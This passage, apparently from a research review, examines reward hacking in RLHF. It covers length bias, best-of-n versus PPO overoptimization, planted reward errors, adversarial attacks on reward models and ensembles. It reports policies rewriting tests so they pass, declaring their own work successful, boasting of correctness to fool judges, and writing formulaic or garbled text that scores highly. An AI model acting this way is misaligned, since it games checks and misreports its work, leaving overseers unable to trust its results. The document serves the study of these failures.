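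A single smooth bias can produce such a curve. Suppose that answer lengths are normally distributed, and measure them in standard deviations from the base policy's average. If training shifts the average by m without changing the spread, the KL divergence is m²/2, so m is √2 · d. Suppose also that extra length first helps and then hurts, so an answer of length L has a true reward of aL − bL². The average true reward then changes by am − bm², or d · (√2a − 2bd), which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. But heavy-tailed errors also made the true reward rise and then fall in simulations by Kwa and colleagues, so the shape alone is not enough to tell which kind of error caused it.

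The proxy scores of the base policy's answers look light-tailed, at least as far as best-of-n could reach. Under best-of-n, the average proxy reward grew slightly more slowly than in proportion to d, which rises by 30% between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. Over the same range, the expected highest of n scores would rise by 32% if the scores were normally distributed, but it would almost quadruple if they followed the power law t⁻³.

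PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if training pushed the policy steadily in one direction. In the length example, m²/2 grows this way when the average moves by the same amount at every step. Some of the movement may not have affected the reward, since Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that affect neither score.

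At equal proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n had similar true rewards, though PPO's was lower at first and reached a higher peak. So over the range both methods covered, there is no sign that PPO found much worse errors than best-of-n.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, runs with and without a penalty had the same true reward, although the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues found, because a run whose penalty only keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point will still end with a higher true reward than an unpenalized run that continues past its peak.

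These curves are averages over many questions, and single answers can look quite different. In one published best-of-n example, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the selected answer is "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23). With n = 100, it is a description of a tornado (0.90), and with n = 30,000, it is a definition of a pothole (0.95). The last two answers are wrong, but they are fluent sentences with only moderately higher scores. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it is a fallible stand-in for human judgment.

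The same rise and fall occurs in training that never samples from the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the PPO curve fitted their results well, and a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Because a policy trained this way doesn't explore, it cannot find a high-scoring output by chance, so the curve is not evidence that a policy has discovered anything by searching.

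### How much of the gain is length

Length is easy to measure, so researchers can estimate how much of a policy's reward gain comes from it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to general questions), RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences) and Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes).

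The researchers sorted outputs from before and after training by length, into bins 20 tokens wide. If a policy gains reward only by writing longer answers, its outputs move to longer bins but the average reward within each bin stays the same. Any gain within the bins must come from something other than length.

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target. For comparison, they sampled eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest. The win rates below are against the base policy, with language models as judges.

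| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 59 → 94 | 203 → 257 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 27% | 53% |
| Win rate, PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 52% | 57% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because few bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept their lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because the base policy's answers were already close to the length limit.

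PPO on length alone did about as well as PPO on the learned reward. The judges may have liked long answers, but training for length must also have changed something else. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Padding an answer with repetition would move the policy far from the base policy, so lengthening it with descriptive detail may have incurred a smaller penalty. Without the penalty, the win rate for length-only training fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although it barely changed on Stack. A policy that follows a smooth bias can thus also really improve its answers, and not all of the gain from length is reward error.

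The reward models in these experiments had strong length biases. Within a batch, the correlation between length and reward was 0.55 to 0.72, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested on open-ended prompts. Policies still drift towards longer answers in recent work. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and that answers grew longer throughout training.

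A length bias can also become stronger as the policy moves away from the preference data. DPO has no separate reward model, but one can calculate an implicit reward from how much more likely training has made each answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that this reward correlated weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models. They suggest that models with limited capacity extrapolate more from simple features.

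### When long training ends in strange text

The best-known case of bizarre output comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained several policies with PPO on an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization people preferred them less often, and eventually people's preferences were negatively correlated with the reward model's predictions.

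The most heavily optimized policy, with a KL divergence of about 250, wrote garbled summaries that followed a template. All eight published examples give a compressed account of the post, then three question marks and the words "negatively effecting", then a complaint containing "dumbass" and a plea for help containing "pls". The posts covered subjects as different as a broken fridge and a man who wants to learn gymnastics. Misspellings such as "thoght wise" also recur.

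The examples don't fit the definition of an isolated outlier well, even though an ordinary summarizer would almost never write them. The wording varies from post to post and each summary keeps the post's subject, so the policy had learned a broad pattern. Several parts of the template also exaggerate things that a good summary of such a post would contain, such as a conflict, its consequences and a request for advice. The policy could have reached this template in small steps, each earning slightly more reward, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't show how the template developed during training.

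In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a language model to the responses in the reward model's training data to track how a policy moves into unfamiliar text. They called a response unsupported if it contained even one token that this model predicted would not occur in that data. The share of unsupported responses rose during PPO, and the number of unsupported tokens increased sharply when the policy began to overoptimize.

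The researchers also paired responses from throughout training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy ranked 75.9% of the supported pairs the same way as a larger gold model, but only 58.1% of the unsupported ones. The second figure is not much better than guessing, so the proxy was unreliable on unfamiliar text. But it did not consistently overrate bad responses, since that would have put its accuracy far below 50%.

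Training can also fail suddenly. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a run that combined a learned reward with an automatic checker. For about 360 steps, long, repetitive answers appeared among the responses that the checker marked wrong. At step 361, some of them passed as correct and earned a reward, and training collapsed within five gradient steps. The policy was already producing repetitive answers before the collapse, so it did not have to find a rare kind of output.

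Other failures involved exploits that are easy to describe. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the policy learned to declare its own work successful and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy's reasoning had become formulaic, apparently because the language model that judged it tended to answer yes. Apologies, self-praise and appeals for agreement are common in ordinary text, so a policy could plausibly have sampled mild versions from the start.

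### Edits, token search and training on the same reward models

These training runs don't show what else the reward models would have overrated. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this. It tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, using simple edits, a gradient-based search for high-scoring tokens, and reinforcement learning.

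Edits that kept a solution's meaning barely changed its score. Rephrasing, for example, lowered scores by an average of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some substantive errors also had little effect. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by only 0.15 for the larger Skywork model, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen model.

The token search took flawed solutions to competition problems and added up to 100 tokens chosen to raise the process reward model's score. For reinforcement learning, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the same competition, using that score as the only reward.

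| Reward model | Average change from rephrasing | Score before and after the best token search | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Not tested | 0.24 → 0.95 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
| Skywork-7B | −0.02 | 0.29 → 0.35 | Not tested |
| Qwen-7B | −0.01 | 0.66 → 0.44 | Reward of 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The tokens that inflated Skywork-1.5B's scores were mostly connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. They also raised the scores of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The reward stayed fairly high when the researchers perturbed the token sequence, which suggests that the model overrates a broad region of text rather than a single isolated string.

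The policy trained on Skywork-1.5B learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. To measure how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the base policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 43% of the gain.

The other 57% may not be a real improvement, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The 43% is approximate because the comparison lacks rephrased answers from the base policy, which would show how much rephrasing lowers Skywork-1.5B's scores in general. If rephrasing normally affects Skywork-1.5B's scores as little as it affects Skywork-7B's, training made the policy's reward about eight times as sensitive to wording as the reward for ordinary solutions. In that case, tests on ordinary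 solutions would have missed the weakness that the policy exploited.

Only Qwen-7B went through all three tests. Rephrasing did not affect its scores and the token search did not find an exploit, but reinforcement learning found one within 100 training steps. The policy eventually answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

The scoring rule probably explains this. A solution's reward is the lowest score of any of its steps, and each step's score depends only on the text up to that point. Ending a solution earlier can therefore never lower its reward, and it raises the reward if it removes the lowest-scoring step. A policy can gradually shorten its solutions until only an opening sentence with no mathematics remains. The base policy could easily produce that sentence, although stopping there would be unusual.

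### Reinforcement learning that seeks out bad answers

Reinforcement learning can also find much stranger text if the reward favours it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trained an attacking policy and an ordinary policy against the same target reward model, but with different objectives. The ordinary policy trained for 150 steps, three times as long as was best for its true reward.

The attacking policy used a second reward model as well. Whenever an answer scored above the base policy's average on the target, its reward was

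R₁ − λ · R₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ was 8, 10 or 12. Answers below the threshold always earned less. Once an answer had passed the threshold, lowering the second model's score by one point was worth as much as raising the target's by 8 to 12 points.

An attack counted as successful if the target ranked an answer above one that the gold model scored higher. On new prompts, the attacking policy succeeded 100% of the time and the ordinary policy 8%, though the attacking policy had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of its four attempts per prompt. Under a stricter test that required the answer to score near the bottom on the gold model, the ordinary policy succeeded 1% of the time. Its answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. In tests on three public reward models, human judges confirmed 79%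 to 100% of attacks from the attacking policy and 18% to 24% of those from ordinary overoptimization.

The attacking policy could reach strange text because its objective rewarded small steps toward it. Ordinary answers differ in how the second model scores them, so even an early batch contains some slightly worse answers with positive advantages. The policy can then make its answers worse little by little, as long as the target model's score stays high. A version that weighted the two reward models equally succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 93% for the full method.

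Zhang and colleagues also used a policy gradient to find high-scoring gibberish, but their policy began with nonsense. These experiments show that policy-gradient training can teach a policy to produce absurd outputs with a high proxy reward. They don't show that ordinary training would, because the researchers changed the objective in one experiment and the starting point in the other.

### What each optimizer can reach

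Best-of-n only picks from samples of the base policy, so it can make an output at most n times as likely. Even with n = 60,000, an output with a base probability of one in a billion would be selected less than once in 10,000 attempts, however high its score. Best-of-n can find moderately rare errors, such as the tornado answer, but finding one doesn't make it more likely to appear in later samples.

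This also limits what we can learn from newer scaling laws. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. The fit was very good, but they optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting outputs of the base policy. Neither method lets a policy learn from its own new outputs.

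A direct search over tokens can find text that no policy would sample. A high score found this way proves that the reward model has an error, but it is only weak evidence that training would find the error.

Policy-gradient training starts from the same outputs as best-of-n, but its changes compound. If each step raises the odds of some kind of output by 10%, 250 steps multiply those odds by about 20 billion. In the earlier example, where answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the longest of 60,000 answers would have about 410 words. A policy that shifted its whole distribution to an average of 1,300 words would have a KL divergence of 242, close to that of the policy that wrote the garbled summaries. Best-of-n would need about 10^105 samples to reach the same divergence.

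At first, then, a policy gradient amplifies differences among answers that the base policy already gives. Later, its own updates have changed the distribution it samples from, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The experiments by Dai and colleagues show this second stage directly. There is also evidence that the first stage does not reliably predict the second. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites Wang et al. (2026), who used calculations made before training to forecast how changes to a reward model would affect the policy. For controlled changes, the forecasts gave the correct ranking over the first 30 steps, but the ranking had reversed by step 200. For real upgrades to reward models, the ranking held.

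### Why the final outputs do not reveal the path

None of these designs can fully separate a smooth bias from an isolated outlier that training happened to sample. To do that, researchers would need to know how probable the exploited outputs were under the base policy, when they first appeared, and how the reward model scored the outputs that led up to them. Judging from the final text alone, the template in the garbled summaries could have grown phrase by phrase or spread from a few chance samples. Saved versions of the policy could show which happened.

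The gold models add another uncertainty because the experiment misses any errors they share with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, a policy that becomes wordier appears to improve. Human judges avoid this problem, but they may also prefer long or confident answers for poor reasons.

These results show no isolated outliers, but that is weak evidence against very rare ones. The ordinary policy in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 64 and four samples per prompt, so it produced fewer than 40,000 answers. If an output's probability stayed at one in a million, the policy had less than a 4% chance of ever sampling it. In *Reward Under Attack*, scores were capped at 1 and GRPO normalized them, so no single answer could have had the huge influence that the heavy-tail theorems describe. Researchers can test the two explanations more directly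 by planting an error whose size, frequency and surroundings they know in advance.

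## Experiments that plant a known error in the reward

Researchers have planted errors in preference data, judge scores and automatic tests. Some have also changed how often the starting policy produces the outputs that benefit from the error.

### Format bias from under 1% of the data

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted an error in preference data. They started with comparisons of answers that contained no bold text or lists, then added pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted answer marked as better. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model preferred the bold answer in 88% of test pairs, up from 57.5%. The same proportion of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

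The researchers then trained policies on reward models with these biases. Given the same number of scored answers, PPO and online DPO, which both keep learning from the policy's latest answers, increased the formatting more than ordinary DPO did. Online DPO was about as biased after a third of its prompts as ordinary DPO was after all of them. Language models commonly use bold text and lists, so these experiments show how readily training amplifies a common trait, not a rare one.

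### A half-point bonus for one trait

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled the exact size of the error. In their test environment, CHERRL, one language-model judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. A second judge checks for a single planted trait, and any answer that has it earns a bonus of 0.5. The first judge's grade stands in for the true reward. In a check by two of the researchers, it differed from human grades by 0.095 on average.

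The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). On each task, they added a reward bonus for one of four traits per run: particular words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the average bonus and the trait's share of top-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

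Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The table also gives an odds ratio, which compares how often the trait occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the trait was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Planted trait | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
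| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | No hacking |
| HealthBench | Format | – | No hacking |

The bonus was the same in every run, so its size cannot explain these differences. The clearest case is the warm tone, which the policy exploited sooner than any other trait on medical questions but never on instruction following. The untrained model produced this tone 99% of the time when asked, so it was not hard to write. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited traits were too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available. This is plausible, but they did not test it by making the traits more common.

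### Does the odds ratio explain the order?

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy discovers a bias toward a trait sooner if the trait tends to accompany good answers, because training for quality then also reinforces the trait. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a similar effect with a planted keyword, "AI". Answers containing the keyword were systematically better, and reward models trained on comparisons of such answers came to favor the keyword itself.

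In CHERRL, runs with lower odds ratios tended to have later onsets (rank correlation −0.83), though the four lowest odds ratios do not correspond exactly to the four latest onsets. With only six runs, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs, which may have been slow for another shared reason.

The odds ratio does not measure how common the trait is. It is 1 whether a phrase appears in 20% of both successful and unsuccessful answers or in 0.02% of both, but in the second case the policy would produce a thousand times fewer examples to learn from.

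A rough calculation suggests that the odds ratio cannot fully explain the slower onset. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of those with self-praise do. If average grades differ by a similar amount, self-praise loses about 0.15 in quality but still gains 0.35 overall. Under an exact gradient, this smaller gain would delay the onset by roughly 40%, but self-praise took four times as long as the planted words on the same task. A difference in initial frequency could account for the rest.

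The researchers also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

| Bonus | HealthBench words: odds ratio, onset | VerInstruct format: odds ratio, onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79, step 133 | 0.88, step 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, step 91 | 0.86, step 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87, step 70 | 0.95, step 262 |

Onset came earlier with a larger bonus, but it always came first for the planted words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between odds ratio and onset holds at every bonus size, but in their figures for these two settings, the planted words had the lower odds ratio at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and still had the earlier onset. The comparison is imperfect because the settings come from different tasks, but it weakens the case for the odds ratio as the main cause.

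The size of the bonus mattered little once the format bias had begun to spread. At each bonus size, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. The researchers attribute this slow spread to the format's difficulty, because the untrained model produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other traits. GRPO's normalization may have hidden part of the effect of a larger bonus. The bonuses also varied only by a factor of about three, so the results reveal little about the enormous errors in the heavy-tail theorems.

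### Making a hack more common before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varies how likely the policy is to cheat while leaving the reward unchanged. It gives models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the full reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or making the test always pass.

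When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept all solutions that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% of answers.

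For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The loophole still gave the full reward, so an error can go unexploited even when exploiting it earns the same reward as a correct answer.

A further test used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Three smaller models all began cheating later when the share was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated at about the same high rate with all three shares, while the other two still cheated less with 5% at the end. The share of cheating examples is not the only factor, because Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated after the same fine-tuning that led other models to cheat. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with cheating in 10% of its demonstrations, and reinforcement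 learning on the proxy reward again quickly led to exploitation.

The demonstrations also affected which hack the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without demonstrations, never rewrote the test and instead changed the target number to match a sum it could compute. Both hacks earned the same reward, so reward size does not explain the difference.

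### Varying frequency and reward separately

*Countdown-Code* varied the frequency of cheating but not the reward for cheating. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) varied both, using flaws that already existed in language-model judges. The judges were supposed to compare answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, but some also accepted worthless responses, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer was correct.

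The researchers chose 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often each judge accepted them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to produce each pattern at a low, medium or high rate, and rotated the rates between runs so that they did not depend on the acceptance rates. The policy trained with GRPO for 300 steps, on 256 responses per step. The prediction rested on a pattern's exposure, the number of accepted examples to expect per step at the start:

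exposure = 256 × (share of responses with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts).

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 33 runs with seeded patterns. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

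In six further runs, one pattern appeared more often, but the judge accepted the other more often. In one pair, the policy initially boasted in 2.1% of responses that its answer was correct, and the judge accepted the boast 61% of the time. A fake explanation appeared in 0.6% of responses, with 90% acceptance. The exposures were 3.3 and 1.35, and the policy exploited the boast first. In another pair, the fake explanation appeared in 1.4% of responses, again with 90% acceptance, while a fake system message appeared in 1.9%, with 30% acceptance. The policy exploited the explanation first, although it was rarer. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

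Exposure expresses the probability-times-reward rule as a quantity that researchers can measure before training. It also predicted the time of onset, which was roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long.

Without the special fine-tuning, these patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the base policy, and three control runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation. Even if a judge accepted all 19, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. Extrapolating the timing rule suggests that exploitation would begin after about 11,000 steps, or after more than a billion steps for a pattern with a probability of one in a billion. These extrapolations go far beyond the data and ignore any help from features that the pattern shares with more common answers.

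In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy later switched from the pattern that spread first to the other one, which the judge accepted more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other responses must beat. A pattern with a higher acceptance rate can then spread, provided the policy still produces it. In a fourth run, the pattern that the judge preferred had disappeared from the outputs by then, so the policy kept the first one. The reward therefore mattered more later in training, but only for patterns that the policy still produced.

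All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, where an accepted hack is often one of the few successes in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. The same initial exposure can therefore affect training runs differently.

### Why initial frequency can mislead

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point of hacking in most of its answers. Their 325 runs used programming problems with two planted loopholes, and varied the model size, order of problems, learning rate and number of answers per problem. Runs that started from the same policy could reach that point at very different times, depending on the training setup. Runs with more answers per problem tended to reach it earlier, as one would expect if the policy must first sample a rare hack.

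This doesn't contradict the results of Lyu and colleagues, who asked which of several patterns would spread first within a run. Deng and colleagues compared onset times across different policies and training setups, and they counted together hacking behaviours that may spread at different rates.

In one of their loopholes, the policy could see a few example tests and earned full reward for passing them, even if its program was wrong in general. At first, most of the wrong programs that passed contained ordinary programming mistakes. Programs that listed the expected answers were much rarer, but came to dominate. This is likely because listing the visible answers works on almost any problem, as copying the hint did in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, whereas each mistake passes only by luck. Which errors training exploits may therefore depend on how often the policy uses a general method,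 rather than how often it produces any particular output.

### A sharp reward for a likely word

A reward error can cause an abrupt change in score without being rare. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which GPT-2 small continued the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward was a sentiment score, usually between −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" scored 1.0.

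Nietzsche's name alone could double the highest normal score, with no intermediate rewards leading up to it. Ordinary PPO still found the bonus easily, and after training the name appeared in 85% of outputs. The experiment is not a test of isolated outliers, because the name was a natural continuation of the opening phrase and the policy could sample it without a gradual path.

The post proposes a change to PPO that targets such peaks. At each position, the algorithm estimates how much better the policy's most probable next token is than a typical sampled token. If the advantage is unusually large, the update makes that token less likely. Across 50 runs with each method, "Nietzsche" appeared in 26% of outputs with this change, and the average sentiment score, excluding the bonus, was about the same as with unmodified PPO.

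The author also trained ten policies on a version that added a point for every use of the word, then measured how the objective changed as the parameters moved away from their trained values. The objective fell much more steeply around these policies than around policies trained without the bonus, especially when only the last layer changed. A steep peak at the end of training does not imply that the policy reached it from a rare sample. The proposed method would do little about a rare outlier at first, since it examines only the tokens to which the policy already assigns the highest probability.

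### Can training reach what the base model almost never writes?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new reasoning problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This dispute bears on the rarest reward errors. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

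In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the base models' existing solutions more frequent, and that the trained models had lost some of them.

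Later evidence partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. But the paper also concludes that longer training can add modest new reasoning ability.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve in 128 attempts only when pre-training had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond the model's existing ability. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the question was still debated in October 2026.

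These experiments cannot show whether training would find an isolated outlier. Even 1,024 attempts would almost never include an output whose probability is one in a million. Also, many different texts can solve a problem, whereas an isolated outlier may be a single string.

The most relevant evidence is from *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), which studied a task on which the base model failed at every attempt. All rewards were zero, so the gradient was zero and the model learned nothing. When the researchers mixed in easier versions of the task, the model learned those first and then the hard one. An isolated outlier has no easier versions to learn first, unless a smooth bias happens to lead towards it.

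### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trains a policy on a reward that contains both a smooth bias and an enormous score for a rare output. Lyu and colleagues come closest, but their judges could only accept or reject a response, and a successful hack scored no higher than a correct answer.

A direct test could add two errors to a clean reward: a small bonus for each extra hundred words, and a bonus of h points for answers that open with a particular nonsense string. Fine-tuning would set the string's initial probability, p, at values from perhaps one in a hundred to one in a million. Testing several values of h at each value of p would separate the effect of the string's rarity from the effect of the bonus's size.

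The most informative comparisons would keep the product of the bonus and the string's probability constant. A 10-point bonus at a probability of one in a thousand and a 1,000-point bonus at one in 100,000 both add 0.01 to the average reward. With 256 answers per step, the first string would appear about once every four steps and the second about once every 390. Under RLOO, the average initial pushes toward the two strings would be nearly equal, but the second would come in rare, large updates. Under GRPO with groups of 16, normalization would make the push toward the first string about 100 times as strong as the push toward the second. Running both algorithms would show how far a high score can compensate for rarity.

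The design would also need runs with only one of the errors, to show whether the length bias helps or hinders the policy in finding the string. In another version, the reward would include the bonus for the string only in answers of more than 600 words. If the policy exploited the string only when the length bias was also present, the smooth bias would have led it to the outlier.

Each condition would need many runs, because the step at which a rare string first appears is random. If the string's probability stayed at one in 100,000, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 92% chance of sampling it at least once. At one in a million, the chance would be 23%. Because researchers know the string, they could also calculate its probability from saved copies of the policy and see whether training on ordinary answers was making it more or less likely before the string had earned a reward.

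## What the success and failure of fixes show about the errors exploited

Until someone runs such an experiment, attempts to prevent reward hacking offer an indirect test. If a fix removes one kind of reward error and hacking stops, the policy was probably exploiting that kind of error. If hacking continues, the policy must be exploiting a different kind. The first inference is weaker, because a fix can also work in ways its designers did not intend.

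### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one reward. It helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error on an output is c + u, where c is common to all the models and u varies independently from model to model. The error in the average of J models then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

so adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Developers can't detect c by checking whether the models disagree, because disagreement depends only on u. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal it. If an output's true quality were a point lower and every model overrated it by a point more, all the scores would be the same.

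Whether reward models share an error doesn't determine whether it is smooth or an isolated outlier. For instance, two models might have smooth but opposite length biases, which would cancel in the average. But absurd scores for strange strings seem more likely than broad biases to be specific to one model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported an early success in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in their random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average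 minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of reward models raised the final true reward by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble or penalizing disagreement among its members eliminated overoptimization, but averaging the scores did not. With PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

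Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

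Ensembles of reward models did help. On a summarization task, best-of-n with the largest single reward models had a win rate of 85.3% against the base policy. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. After PPO, overoptimization was also rarest with the separately pretrained ensemble.

A policy trained with PPO on an ensemble of five reward models wrote lists in about half of its answers to general requests, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. On the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

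Policies trained against three of the five individual reward models also wrote lists in about half of their answers. If three models give a bonus for lists and two do not, the average gives 60% of the bonus, and a policy trained for long enough can exploit it. Lists, length and copying are common in ordinary text, so these results are direct evidence that policies exploit broad biases.

The two studies' different setups may explain their conclusions. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and judge the results, which hides any bias it shared with the reward models. The remaining errors came from learning imperfectly from those labels, and such errors are more likely to differ between models. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments for two of their tasks and counted specific traits in the outputs. They suggest that reward models also tend to extrapolate in the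 same way once a policy's outputs leave the range of the training data.

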